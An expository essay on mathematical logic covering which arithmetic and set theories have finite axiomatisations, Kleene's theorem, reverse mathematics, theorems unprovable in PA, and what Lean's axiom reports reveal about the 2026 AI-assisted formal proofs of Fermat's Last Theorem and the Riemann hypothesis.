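Q's axioms for addition prove the base case and the induction step for 0 + x = x. PA also has the induction scheme, so it proves that 0 + x = x for every x, which Q cannot prove.

A checker can compare an axiom of Q with a stored list, symbol by symbol. For induction, it also needs the formula A, which it uses to build the instance. It then compares that instance with the line in the proof.

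A theory has a finite axiomatisation if some finite list of sentences in its own language has the same theorems. Joining the sentences with "and" always gives a single equivalent axiom, so the number of axioms means little. A theory whose usual axioms include a scheme may still have a finite axiomatisation.

### Which theories have a finite list

The theories IΣn are a good example. IΣn allows induction for Σn formulas, which begin with n alternating blocks of unbounded quantifiers, the first of them "there is". There are infinitely many such formulas, but for each n there is a single formula Sat(e, x) that expresses "the Σn formula with code e is true of x". As Gruza, Kołodziejczyk and Łełyk (2025), in *Tightness and solidity in fragments of Peano Arithmetic*, explain, EFA can prove for each particular Σn formula A, with code a, that Sat(a, x) is equivalent to A(x). One sentence can then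 replace the whole scheme:

∀e [(Sat(e, 0) ∧ ∀x (Sat(e, x) → Sat(e, S(x)))) → ∀x Sat(e, x)]

Substituting a for e gives induction for A. The sentence is already an axiom of IΣn, because Sat is a Σn formula and the sentence is its induction axiom, with e as an extra variable. Together with a finite list of axioms for EFA, it axiomatises IΣn for every n ≥ 1, as Henk and Pakhomov (2016) recall in *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic*.

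EFA needs a similar trick for bounded formulas. One can check whether a bounded formula is true of x by filling in a table of truth values for its parts. The code of this table may be exponentially larger than x, but EFA proves that numbers of this size exist.

| Theory | Finite axiomatisation? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Q | Yes | Its seven axioms are single sentences |
| S^1_2 | Yes | One universal formula stands in for all Σᵇ₁ formulas |
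| IΔ0 (EFA without exponentiation) | Open | No suitable truth predicate is known |
| EFA | Yes | It can define truth for bounded formulas |
| PRA | No | Each finite part covers only some primitive recursive functions |
| IΣn, for n at least 1 | Yes | It can define truth for Σn formulas |
| PA | No | It proves every finite part of itself consistent |
| ACA0 (PA with sets of numbers) | Yes | A few operations build all the sets it needs |
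| ZFC | No | It proves every finite part of itself consistent |
| NBG (ZFC with classes) | Yes | A few operations build all the classes it needs |

The table shows that whether a theory has a finite axiom list has little to do with how weak it is. A more extreme case is IOpen, which consists of Q and induction for quantifier-free formulas. IOpen is weaker than EFA, yet Kovalyov (2023) proves in *Fragments of IOpen* that IOpen has no finite axiomatisation.

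*Primitive recursive reverse mathematics* (2022) defines PRA in a language with a symbol for every primitive recursive function, so a finite list of axioms would leave nearly all of them unmentioned. Restating PRA with only + and · gives a version of IΣ1 with a rule in place of the induction scheme. The rule lets one infer ∀x A(x) after proving A(0) and ∀x (A(x) → A(S(x))) as theorems. According to *Fragments of arithmetic and cyclic proofs* (2025), this version has no finite axiomatisation either, and nor does the corresponding version of IΣn for any n above 0. But IΣ1 itself has one and proves the same Π2 sentences as PRA, so a user who wants a finite list at this strength can take IΣ1.

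### The open case

IΔ0 has the axioms of Q, with ≤, and induction for bounded formulas. Without exponentiation, it cannot prove that the table of truth values always exists. A cleverer truth predicate might avoid the table, and Enayat, Łełyk and Visser (2025), in *Completions of Restricted Complexity I, Weak Arithmetical Theories*, say it would be very difficult to prove that no such predicate exists. *The Small-Is-Very-Small Principle* (2018) lists the finite axiomatisability of IΔ0 as an open problem, and it appears to remain open. Logicians have few tools for solving it. According to Honzik, Ježil and Narusevych (2026), in *Forcing in bounded arithmetic and set theory*, everything known about the limits of IΔ0 comes from Gödel's incompleteness theorem and Parikh's theorem on bounded formulas.

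There is good reason to expect that IΔ0 has no finite axiom list. If it had one, adding the axiom that the smash operation is total would give a finite list for the theory S2. S2 is the union of an increasing series of theories that starts with S^1_2, each allowing induction for formulas with more alternations of bounded quantifiers than the last. Proving the axioms on the list for S2 would use only finitely many axioms of S2, all of which appear by some stage of the series, so the series would stop growing at that stage.

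The series matches the *polynomial hierarchy*, a series of classes of computational problems that begins with P and NP and also grows by adding quantifiers. Ježil and Tsintsilidas (2026) recall in *Parallelism and Adaptivity in Student-Teacher Witnessing* that if the hierarchy never stops growing, neither does the series of theories. A finite axiom list for IΔ0 would therefore imply that the hierarchy stops at some level, which complexity theorists have long thought unlikely.

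### Why PA and ZFC have no finite list

Czesław Ryll-Nardzewski proved that PA has no finite axiomatisation, and Richard Montague proved the same for ZFC, as Zach (2008) notes in *finite axiomatisation*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics. Both results follow from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

If PA is consistent, no finite list of axioms has the same theorems as PA. Suppose a finite list F did. The proofs in PA of the sentences in F use only finitely many induction axioms. All of those belong to IΣn for some n, so IΣn proves everything in F, and therefore everything PA proves. PA proves that IΣn is consistent, so IΣn would prove its own consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out unless IΣn is inconsistent.

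This argument relies on PA's ability to prove the consistency of each IΣn. The consistency proof uses a truth predicate for formulas up to some fixed complexity. It first shows that one can rewrite any IΣn proof of 0 = 1 so that no line exceeds this complexity. It then shows by induction that every line of the rewritten proof is true, because the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth. Since 0 = 1 is not true, no such proof exists. The induction formula contains the truth predicate and is more complex than a Σn formula, so PA allows this induction, but IΣn does not.

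For ZFC, the argument uses the stages in which sets are built up. The first stage V₀ is empty, each successor stage is the set of all subsets of the one before, and each limit stage is the union of all earlier stages. Montague's reflection theorem states that for any formula of set theory, ZF proves that some stage V_α agrees with the whole universe about that formula. We can apply this to the conjunction of any finite list of ZFC's axioms. These axioms hold in the universe, so they also hold in some V_α. That V_α is a set that satisfies the whole list, so ZFC proves the list consistent. If the list proved every theorem of ZFC, it would therefore prove its own consistency.

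Extending PA to a consistent theory with a finite axiom list requires new vocabulary. As Henk and Pakhomov point out, every consistent extension of PA in the language of arithmetic proves the consistency of each of its finite parts, so adding more axioms about numbers cannot make the list finite.

### Kleene's theorem

Stephen Kleene showed in 1952 that new vocabulary is nearly always enough. A small example shows how it can help. Take the theory whose only symbol is =, with the axioms "there are at least 2 objects", "there are at least 3 objects" and so on. No finite list in this language will do, because any finite number of its theorems already follow from "there are at least n objects" for some n, and this is true of a world with exactly n objects. But if we add a relation <, three axioms are enough:

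1. ¬ x < x
2. (x < y ∧ y < z) → x < z
3. ∀x ∃y x < y

For every object, axiom 3 gives a larger one. Repeating this step gives a chain, and the first two axioms prevent it from returning to an earlier object, so there are infinitely many objects. The new theory proves nothing else about =, since any countably infinite collection can be ordered like the natural numbers.

Craig and Vaught (1958), in *Finite Axiomatizability using additional predicates*, prove that if a program can list the axioms of a theory U, and U is true only in infinite structures, then U has a finitely axiomatised conservative extension in a language with additional predicates. Kleene's theorem also covers theories with finite structures if their logic lacks the identity symbol. Pakhomov and Visser (2018), in *On a Question of Krajewski's*, prove a version in which a single new two-place relation is enough. New one-place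 properties are not always enough. For example, they are not enough for the theory of infinitely many objects.

The proof builds the finite theory in three parts:

1. A few axioms describe a weak theory of numbers or finite sets, which can represent formulas by codes. Pakhomov and Visser use a set theory with an empty set and an operation that adds one member to a set.
2. A few more axioms describe truth for sentences of U's language. "Not B" is true exactly when B is not true, "B or C" is true exactly when B is true or C is true, and "there is an x with B(x)" is true exactly when B is true of some object. The list is finite because the language has only finitely many symbols.
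3. One last axiom states that every axiom of U is true.

To recover an old axiom B, we prove in the new theory, by calculation, that B is on U's list. The last axiom then gives "B is true". From this we derive B itself by applying the truth axioms to one connective or quantifier at a time. If U is PA, for instance, "the sentence ∀x S(x) ≠ 0 is true" becomes "for every x, the formula S(x) ≠ 0 is true of x", and then ∀x S(x) ≠ 0.

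The extension is conservative. Any countable structure that satisfies U is infinite, so its objects can also serve as codes for formulas, and we can interpret the truth predicate as actual truth in the structure. The last axiom then holds because the structure satisfies U. Any theorem of the new theory that uses only the old vocabulary is therefore true in every countable structure that satisfies U, so it has a proof in U.

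A theory can state that all axioms of ZF are true without being able to prove ZF consistent. Enayat (2026), in *Tarskian Truth Theories over Set Theory*, studies such a theory, which adds to ZF a truth predicate and a sentence stating that all instances of replacement are true. It is finitely axiomatisable and conservative over ZF. Proving that all theorems of ZF are true because its axioms are would require induction on the length of proofs for a formula that mentions truth, and the theory does not provide this induction. If the separation scheme is extended to allow such formulas, the theory can carry out the induction and prove ZF consistent.

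Neither PA nor ZFC has a weakest finite replacement. Pakhomov and Visser show that if a theory has no finite axiomatisation, then every finitely axiomatised conservative extension of it has a strictly weaker one in the same enlarged vocabulary.

### ACA0 and NBG

Few people would want to work in Kleene's artificial extensions, but PA and ZFC have natural ones. ACA0 adds variables for sets of numbers to PA, and replaces the induction scheme by one sentence about all sets X:

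∀X [(0 ∈ X ∧ ∀x (x ∈ X → S(x) ∈ X)) → ∀x x ∈ X]

This is useful only if there are enough sets, so ACA0 also has a comprehension scheme, by which the numbers that satisfy a formula form a set if the formula does not quantify over sets. To prove the instance of PA's induction scheme for a formula A, we form the set of numbers that satisfy A and apply the sentence above. *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014) notes that ACA0 has a finite axiomatisation and is conservative over PA for sentences of arithmetic. It is conservative because we can turn any structure that satisfies PA into one that satisfies ACA0, without changing the numbers, by letting the sets be the collections that formulas of arithmetic define in it.

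NBG does the same for ZFC. Besides sets it has *classes*, which can be too large to be sets, such as the class of all sets. The replacement scheme becomes one sentence: if a class F is a function and a is a set, then the values of F on the members of a form a set. Every formula that quantifies only over sets defines a class, and this too follows from a finite list, because a few operations on classes can mirror the way a formula is put together. Take the formula "y has no members", or ¬∃x x ∈ y:

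1. Start with the class of all pairs (x, y) in which x ∈ y.
2. Swap the order, which gives the pairs (y, x) with x ∈ y.
3. Keep only the first entries. These are the sets y that have some member x.
4. Take the complement, which leaves the sets with no members.

"There is" corresponds to dropping an entry from each tuple, "not" to taking a complement, and "and" to taking an intersection. Further axioms rearrange the entries of longer tuples.

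The limit on formulas is essential in both theories. Morse–Kelley set theory, which also lets formulas that quantify over classes define classes, is stronger than ZFC and has no finite axiomatisation. ACA0 with induction for all formulas, including those that quantify over sets, proves that PA is consistent.

A user who trusts PA can therefore accept an arithmetical theorem of ACA0, and a user who trusts ZFC can accept NBG's theorems about sets. Both extensions also make some proofs far shorter.

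### How checkers handle schemes

Proof checkers have at least four ways of dealing with principles such as induction and separation.

| Method | Example | Form of the principle | What the checker has to get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single axioms | NBG in a first-order prover | One sentence about all classes | Comparison with a fixed list |
| Metavariables | Metamath | A template with a letter for any formula | Substitution and its side conditions |
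| Quantification over predicates | HOL Light | One sentence about all predicates | Substitution of a predicate for a variable |
| Built-in rules | Lean | A rule that comes with each inductive type | Which types users may declare |

Metamath's method is closest to the way logicians write schemes. The user cites the template and supplies a formula, and the checker substitutes it for the template's letter. The checker must also enforce the scheme's side conditions. In the separation scheme, ∀a ∃b ∀x (x ∈ b ↔ (x ∈ a ∧ A(x))), A must not mention b. Otherwise we could choose "x ∉ b" for A, and any member x of a would be in b exactly when it is not in b. This is a contradiction, so a checker that did not enforce the condition would accept a proof of any statement.

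HOL needs no template for induction, because its variables can stand for predicates:

∀P [(P(0) ∧ ∀n (P(n) → P(S(n)))) → ∀n P(n)]

HOL's induction sentence looks just like ACA0's, but it is much stronger. In ACA0, induction applies to sets that the theory can prove to exist using formulas without set quantifiers. In HOL, it applies to predicates defined by any formula, even one that quantifies over all predicates.

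One advantage of a finite list is that people can read and compare all of it. Two groups with different checkers can confirm that they use the same axioms by comparing two short files, and there are no side conditions on axioms to forget. A finite list also suits automated first-order provers, which take a finite list of sentences as input and cannot use a scheme unless someone chooses the instances in advance. Art Quaife used NBG with one such prover, Otter, in the early 1990s.

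But a finite list can be harder to understand than the scheme it replaces. Most people who accept NBG do so because they accept that every suitable formula defines a class. An axiom about rearranging the entries of triples is obvious enough on its own, but it takes a proof to see that the whole list gives a class for every such formula. Kleene's construction is worse, because its last axiom contains a definition of "is an axiom of U" in terms of codes, and a mistake in that definition could make a false statement provable. The definition is a long formula that does the same job as a few lines of program and is harder to test.

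A finite axiom list also saves little code. A checker already needs substitution for its quantifier rules, so an induction scheme requires only a little more. Peano Lab's kernel handles all of PA in 234 lines. Even a checker for Q uses templates, since modus ponens has to work for all formulas A and B. A finite list is therefore useful for a first-order prover, but for a small kernel it makes little difference to what the user has to trust.

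### Why counting axioms misleads

Axioms are easy to turn into rules. *Fragments of arithmetic and cyclic proofs* notes that adding the induction rule for all formulas to Q makes it equivalent to PA. In this form PA has the same seven axioms as Q, so a command that printed the axioms behind each theorem would never show more than those seven, even for a theorem that Q cannot prove.

Lean's three named axioms are similarly misleading. A Lean proof by induction that 0 + n = n for every n uses none of them, because the induction comes from the rule for the type of natural numbers. Users can declare new inductive types without limit, and each has its own induction rule, so Lean's rules serve the same purpose as infinitely many axioms. The list also omits Lean's universes. A fair count would include all the typing rules, but it would still be a poor measure of strength. HOL Light also has three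 axioms, but Lean's theory proves HOL consistent.

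## What a weak theory can and cannot prove

A weak base theory is useful only if it proves the theorems people want to check. Most theorems about whole numbers seem provable from weak axioms. EFA, which has exponentiation but allows induction only for bounded formulas, proves a large part of textbook number theory. Logicians know of only a few natural theorems about finite objects that PA cannot prove.

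### Number theory in EFA

Euclid's theorem that there is a prime above every number n shows how EFA works. The proof needs a number that every number from 1 to n divides. EFA can find one by induction on m, for m up to n, using this formula:

there is a y with 0 < y ≤ n^m such that every number from 1 to m divides y

For m = 0, y = 1 works. If y works for m, then y · (m + 1) works for m + 1, and it is at most n^(m+1) because m + 1 ≤ n. All the quantifiers are bounded, so EFA allows this induction. Now take the y for m = n. Dividing y + 1 by any number from 2 to n leaves remainder 1, so the smallest divisor of y + 1 above 1 is a prime larger than n. The proof uses exponentiation only to guarantee that n^n exists. Alex Wilkie asked whether IΔ0, which lacks exponentiation, can prove Euclid's theorem some other way, and this appears to be still open.

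Exponentiation also lets EFA represent finite sets. The binary digits of a number below 2^n can record which of the numbers 0 to n − 1 belong to a set, so "for every subset" becomes a bounded quantifier. Real numbers take more work because one has to use rational approximations and track the errors. Jeremy Avigad's *Number theory and elementary arithmetic* explains how EFA can prove many theorems of number theory and combinatorics this way. One of the hardest is the prime number theorem, which gives the approximate number of primes below n. Its original proof uses complex analysis, but Gaisi Takeuti showed how to reduce that proof to PA, and in 1994 Charalampos Cornaros and Costas Dimitracopoulos showed that EFA is enough.

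In 1999 the logician Harvey Friedman conjectured that EFA proves every theorem in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, whose statement involves only finite objects (Glivický and Kala, 2016, *Fermat’s Last Theorem and Catalan’s Conjecture in Weak Exponential Arithmetics*). The published proof may still use any amount of analysis or set theory. Friedman (2000), in *Quadratic Axioms/Literature Conjectures*, adds that one can axiomatise EFA with statements from the standard number theory literature, if the language has variables for finite sets of integers.

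The conjecture would be false for finite mathematics as a whole. Szemerédi's regularity lemma, which first appeared in a conference volume, states that one can divide the points of any network into a limited number of groups so that the edges between most pairs of groups are spread almost evenly. Timothy Gowers proved in 1997 that the number of groups needed can grow like a tower of exponentials whose height increases as the permitted unevenness shrinks. EFA cannot prove the lemma or the existence of all such towers, but PRA can prove both.

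### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. It is a Π1 sentence, and Andrew Wiles published the proof in the *Annals* in 1995, so Friedman's conjecture applies to it. But the proof seems at first to need more than ZFC. *Andrew Wiles' Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (Wheeler, 2023) traces the reason through the citations. Wiles cites Barry Mazur, who cites work by Alexander Grothendieck and Jean Dieudonné that relies on *universes*. A universe is a set so large that the usual operations on its members never lead outside it. ZFC cannot prove that a universe exists, because a universe amounts to an inaccessible cardinal.

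Number theorists always believed they could avoid universes with enough effort, but nobody had shown how. McLarty (2011), in *The large structures of Grothendieck founded on finite order arithmetic*, rebuilds Grothendieck's general tools in theories no stronger than *finite order arithmetic*, which deals with numbers, sets of numbers, sets of those, and so on up to any fixed finite level, and is roughly as strong as HOL. The main obstacle was ZFC's replacement scheme. A standard construction starts from an algebraic structure and builds an endless sequence of structures, each from the one before, and textbooks use replacement to collect them into a set. McLarty instead starts with a set of functions large enough to contain the whole sequence, so he only has to pick out part of a set that already exists.

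The general tools need at least finite order arithmetic, because one of the structures they describe is already that strong. Getting Wiles's proof down to PA would mean replacing the general theorems with the special cases it uses. Angus Macintyre sketched such a project in 2011, but nobody appears to have completed it. In a message that Avigad reproduces in *Number theory and elementary arithmetic*, Matt Frank reported that mathematicians who knew the proof thought it did not depend on discontinuous functions. If so, it should fit into a system like ACA0, which is conservative over PA. Frank was relaying a second-hand opinion, and he conceded that the proof was too long and difficult for anyone to be confident. Avigad thought in 2002 that logicians were a long way from knowing whether EFA could handle the proof's machinery.

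Much weaker theories give definite answers for particular exponents:

| Theory | Exponents | What logicians know |
|---|---|---|
| ZFC with universes | All n | Provable, by Wiles's proof and the works it cites |
| Finite order arithmetic | All n | Provable if Wiles's proof needs only the tools that McLarty rebuilt |
| PA | All n | Widely expected, and Macintyre has a plan |
| EFA | All n | Open (Friedman's conjecture) |
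| IE1, a small part of EFA | n = 4, 6 and 10, among others | Provable (Smith, 1992) |
| T^0_2, a relative of S^1_2 with less induction | n = 3 | Not provable (Kołodziejczyk, 2011) |
| IOpen, with induction for quantifier-free formulas | n = 3 | Not provable (Shepherdson, 1964) |

To show that IOpen does not prove the case n = 3, John Shepherdson built a structure that satisfies all its axioms but also contains infinitely large "numbers", some of which solve x³ + y³ = z³. Glivický and Kala use a similar method to show how much depends on induction for powers. Their theory has every true sentence about addition and multiplication as an axiom, together with a new power function that obeys the usual laws of exponents but has no induction of its own. The theory does not prove Fermat's Last Theorem for this function, because the equation can have solutions with infinitely large exponents. (In their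 example, the power function is undefined for some inputs.)

The Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, produced in August 2026 uses 29,511 theorems and follows a 1995 account of Wiles's argument, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. Kevin Buzzard, who compiled the proof, writes in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that it adds nothing mathematically. It is useful to logicians, though, because it is the first version with no citations left to trace, so a program could search it for every use of a large universe. It also proves deep results such as Mazur's theorem only in the special cases that the argument needs, which is what a translation into PA would require. Nobody appears to have attempted either the search or the translation.

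Avigad points out that a proof of the theorem in EFA might just encode analytic or infinitary ideas, which people would still need in order to understand the proof. An EFA proof would therefore not settle whether the theorem needs those ideas. Logic defines precisely what a theory can derive, but it has no comparable definition of which ideas people need to understand a proof.

### Finding the axioms a theorem needs

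*Reverse mathematics*, which Friedman started in the 1970s and Stephen Simpson did much to develop, is the study of which axioms a theorem needs, and its method is to derive axioms from theorems. It starts from a weak theory called RCA0, which has variables for numbers and for sets of numbers. RCA0 has the induction of IΣ1, and it guarantees that a set exists only if a program can decide what belongs to it. If RCA0 plus an axiom A proves a theorem, and RCA0 plus the theorem proves A, then adding an axiom weaker than A to RCA0 would not be enough to prove the theorem.

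Take the theorem that every increasing sequence of rational numbers with an upper bound has a limit. ACA0 proves it, because a formula of arithmetic can define the set of rationals that some member of the sequence exceeds, and this set determines the limit. For the reverse direction, assume the theorem and let f be any computable function on the natural numbers that never takes the same value twice. Consider the sums

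aₙ = 2^(−f(0)) + 2^(−f(1)) + … + 2^(−f(n))

The sums aₙ increase and never exceed 2, so they have a limit a. To decide whether f takes the value k, we can search for an n with a − aₙ < 2^(−k). If f took the value k after n, the sum would grow by at least another 2^(−k), which is more than remains. So we only need to look for k among f(0), …, f(n). A program given a can therefore decide which numbers are values of f, so RCA0 proves that the set of these values exists.

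This set can be uncomputable. If f lists the programs that halt, in the order in which they halt, then no program can decide which programs are in the set, because that is the halting problem. The same argument works when f is computable from a set we already have, and repeating it once for each quantifier in a definition gives every set that ACA0 provides. The theorem about limits is therefore equivalent to the main axiom of ACA0.

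The Heine–Borel theorem needs a weaker axiom. The theorem is that if infinitely many open intervals cover all the numbers from 0 to 1, then finitely many of them do. This is a simple example of *compactness*, a property that lets mathematicians replace infinitely many conditions with finitely many. The matching axiom is *weak König's lemma*: every infinite tree of finite sequences of 0s and 1s has an infinite branch. RCA0 with this axiom is called WKL0.

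To prove Heine–Borel in WKL₀, let I₀, I₁, I₂, … be open intervals that cover [0, 1]. Each sequence of n binary digits picks out one of 2ⁿ equal pieces of [0, 1] by repeated halving, with 0 for the left half and 1 for the right. The tree consists of the sequences whose piece is not contained in any single one of I₀, …, Iₙ. If the tree were infinite, it would have an infinite branch by weak König's lemma, and the pieces along the branch would shrink to a single point. Some interval Iₖ contains this point, so it also contains all sufficiently small pieces along the branch, which contradicts their sequences being in the tree. The tree is therefore finite, and has no sequences of some length n. Each of the 2ⁿ pieces then lies inside one of I₀, …, Iₙ, so these finitely many intervals cover [0, 1].

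Conversely, RCA0 can derive weak König's lemma from Heine–Borel. Given a tree with no infinite branch, we turn each sequence outside the tree into an open interval. These intervals, with some others to fill the gaps between them, cover the line from 0 to 1. By Heine–Borel, finitely many of them are enough, so every sufficiently long sequence lies outside the tree, and the tree is finite.

No such equivalence is possible for Fermat's Last Theorem. The ordinary natural numbers, with only the computable sets, satisfy RCA0 and every true sentence of arithmetic, but they do not satisfy weak König's lemma. A theorem purely about numbers therefore cannot imply the lemma. In number theory, the method can only measure the strength of the analytic tools in a proof, and a different proof of the same theorem may not use those tools.

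### Using compactness while trusting only PRA

Charles Parsons proved around 1970 that IΣ1 is conservative over PRA for Π2 sentences, and Friedman extended this to WKL0. A user who trusts only PRA can therefore accept a Π2 theorem proved in WKL0, even if the proof uses the Heine-Borel theorem that any sequence of open intervals covering [0,1] has a finite subcover.

Leo Harrington showed that adding weak König's lemma to RCA0, which gives WKL0, doesn't make any new sentences about numbers provable. His proof starts with any countable structure that satisfies RCA0 and takes an infinite tree that has no infinite branch in that structure. One can add a branch as a new set without changing the numbers or breaking the induction axioms. The new sets may bring new trees, so one repeats the step until every infinite tree has a branch. The resulting structure satisfies WKL0 and has the same numbers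 as the original. If RCA0 doesn't prove some sentence about numbers, that sentence is false in some countable structure satisfying RCA0. It is then also false in the extended structure, so WKL0 doesn't prove it either. RCA0 proves the same sentences about numbers as IΣ1, and the result for PRA then follows from Parsons's theorem. Wilfried Sieg later gave a mechanical method for turning WKL0 proofs of Π2 sentences into PRA proofs, though the PRA proofs can be much longer.

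WKL0 covers a good deal of mathematics. It proves that a continuous function on a closed interval has a maximum, that every countable commutative ring with 1 ≠ 0 has a prime ideal, and that every consistent countable theory has a model. In 2018 Ludovic Patey and Keita Yokoyama showed that PRA still proves all the Π2 consequences when an infinite form of Ramsey's theorem is added to WKL0. This form says that if we colour every pair of natural numbers red or blue, some infinite set has all its pairs in one colour. Simpson and Rick Smith had already described a weaker version of WKL0 in 1986 that is conservative over EFA for Π2 sentences.

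### Theorems beyond PA

Most of the known natural theorems that PA cannot prove are Π2 sentences that involve a computable function growing too fast for PA to prove it total. Reuben Goodstein's theorem of 1944 is the easiest to state. It concerns sequences that start with a number written in base 2, with its exponents, their exponents, and so on also written in base 2. Replacing every 2 by 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next term. That term is written in base 3 in the same way, then every 3 is replaced by 4 and 1 is subtracted, and so on. The theorem says that every such sequence reaches 0. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4 = 2², it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, 109, and the number of steps to reach 0 has more than 121 million digits.

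Goodstein's theorem states that the sequence reaches 0 from any starting number. The proof replaces the base with ω, the first infinite ordinal, so the sequence from 4 becomes ω^ω, ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2, ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 and so on. Changing the base doesn't change the ordinal, and subtracting 1 makes it smaller, so the sequence must end. PA can prove termination only for programs that count down from some fixed ordinal below ε₀, but the starting numbers 2, 2², 2^(2²) and so on give ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on, which eventually pass every ordinal below ε₀. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that the number of steps, as a function of the starting number, outgrows every function that PA can prove total. PA therefore cannot prove the theorem for all starting numbers at once, although it can prove it for each one.

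The Paris–Harrington theorem of 1977 strengthens the finite form of Ramsey's theorem. It states that for all e, r and k there is an N such that, however we colour the e-element subsets of {1, …, N} with r colours, some subset H of {1, …, N} has at least k members and all its e-element subsets have the same colour. The theorem also requires the number of members of H to be at least the value of its smallest member, which is true of {3, 7, 20} but not of {4, 7, 20}. PRA proves the theorem without this last condition, but with it the smallest possible N, as a function of e, r and k, grows too fast for PA to prove that such an N always exists. The usual proof combines compactness with the infinite form of Ramsey's theorem for every e. The extra strength comes from the infinite form, which ACA0 cannot prove for all e at once.

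Friedman's finite form of Kruskal's tree theorem is unprovable even in ATR0, a theory much stronger than PA because it can repeat ACA0's set-building steps along any well-ordering, even an infinite one. A tree here is a finite set of points that branches upwards from a root. One tree embeds in another if we can map its points to distinct points of the other so that the point where any two branches meet goes to the point where their images meet. The theorem states that for every k there is an n such that, in any list of n trees in which the i-th tree has at most k + i points, some tree embeds in a later one. ATR0 cannot prove this because the smallest such n, as a function of k, outgrows every function that is provably total in ATR0.

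| Theorem | Function that grows too fast | Theory that cannot prove it | Theory that can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularity lemma | Number of groups, for a given unevenness | EFA | PRA |
| Goodstein | Steps to reach 0, from a given start | PA | HOL |
| Paris–Harrington | Smallest N, for given e, r and k | PA | HOL |
| Finite tree theorem | Smallest n, for a given k | ATR0 | HOL |

Sentences of this kind also come up in proofs that a program always halts. They are less relevant to Fermat's Last Theorem or the Riemann hypothesis, because these are Π1 or have a Π1 form, and if a true Π1 sentence is unprovable in PA, it must be for a different reason.

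Adding a true Π1 sentence P to PA as an axiom does not let it prove any faster-growing functions total. Suppose PA with P proves that some program halts on every input. Change the program so that, while it runs, it also searches for a counterexample to P and stops if it finds one. PA alone proves that the changed program always halts, because either P holds and the original program halts, or P fails and the search succeeds. Since P is true, the search never succeeds, and the changed program gives the same outputs as the original.

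The main way to show that PA does not prove a true Π1 sentence is to derive the consistency of PA from it. Friedman constructed combinatorial Π1 sentences that imply the consistency of theories far stronger than ZFC, but nobody has done anything similar for a theorem that number theorists already cared about.

### The Riemann hypothesis as a statement about whole numbers

The Riemann hypothesis is about the complex numbers at which the zeta function equals zero. Apart from the negative even integers, all of them should have real part 1/2. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how this statement entered Mathlib. PA cannot talk about complex functions directly, but in 1976 Martin Davis, Yuri Matiyasevich and Julia Robinson published an equivalent statement that needs only whole numbers and fractions. Let L(j) be the least common multiple of the numbers from 1 to j, and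 let D(n) = L(1) · L(2) · … · L(n − 1), with D(1) = 1. The Riemann hypothesis holds exactly if, for every n ≥ 1,

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/D(n) − n²/2)² < 36n³

For n = 5, D(5) = 1 · 2 · 6 · 12 = 144. The sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/144 is about 5.55, and n²/2 is 12.5. The square of their difference is about 48, which is below 36 · 125 = 4,500. A program can do this calculation exactly for any n, though it soon becomes impractical, so the statement is Π1. The numbers involved stay below a fixed tower of exponentials, so the statement can also be expressed in EFA.

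The inequality works because L(j) depends only on the primes up to j and their powers. The logarithm of L(j) is close to j, and the zeros of the zeta function determine how close. The sum of fractions up to 1/D(n) is roughly the logarithm of D(n), so it is near 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1), or about n²/2. If all the relevant zeros have real part 1/2, the error is at most a constant times n^(3/2), and its square is at most a constant times n³. A careful estimate gives the constant 36. If some zero had a larger real part b, the error would repeatedly reach the order of n^(1+b), and the inequality would eventually fail.

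The Π1 form reduces what a user of the November 2026 proof has to believe. That proof is in Lean, whose theory corresponds to ZFC with inaccessible cardinals. Lean's theory also proves the equivalence, which takes only standard complex analysis, so the inequality is a Π1 theorem of that theory. It therefore holds for every n if the theory is consistent, and the user doesn't have to believe that inaccessible cardinals exist.

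A weaker theory may well be enough, but this is a guess. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi quotes Alpöge's description of the argument, which adapts a counting method of Stepanov's using Fourier analysis and a chain of "theta lifts", which carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. Tools like these usually fit into ACA0 or less once someone replaces their general theory with the cases the proof uses. For a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain has length √X, so it grows without limit. EFA can handle a construction with a growing number of steps if its objects stay below a fixed tower of exponentials, but not if each step makes them exponentially larger. Anyone trying to carry out the proof in EFA would have to check early on how fast the objects grow. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument greatly, and a simpler proof might show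 whether a weaker theory is enough sooner than an analysis of 17 million lines would.

### What an axiom report leaves out

Lean's command `#print axioms` lists every declared axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through the definitions and lemmas its proof uses. For most of Mathlib it prints some or all of the three standard axioms, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. An extra name appears if the author left a gap with Lean's placeholder `sorry`, assumed an unproved conjecture as an axiom, or used a step that relies on compiled code.

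The large AI proofs of 2026 do well on this test. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the five main theorems of the Riemann proof depend only on the three standard axioms, according to a log published by the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland. TecnoAndroid's *Ipotesi di Riemann, la dimostrazione con Claude passa i test Lean* reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked the axioms separately. Anthropic reports the same result for Fermat's Last Theorem.

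These checks rule out hidden assumptions, but they do not show how weak a theory would have sufficed. Nobody appears to have determined that for any of the major AI proofs of 2026. TechRadar's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* quotes Buzzard as saying that the Fermat proof assumes nothing except "the axioms of mathematics". In Lean these include the built-in rules for universes and inductive types, which the command never lists. It prints the same three names whether a proof needs several universes or could be redone by a logician in EFA. Carneiro has called Lean's logic a "very strong axiomatic framework", according to MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics*.

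The report can also make a proof look stronger than it is. Lean's automated tactics often use `Classical.choice` in proofs about small whole numbers that don't need it. In set theory, Gödel's work on choice shows that any sentence about natural numbers that can be proved with choice (in ZFC) can also be proved without it (in ZF).

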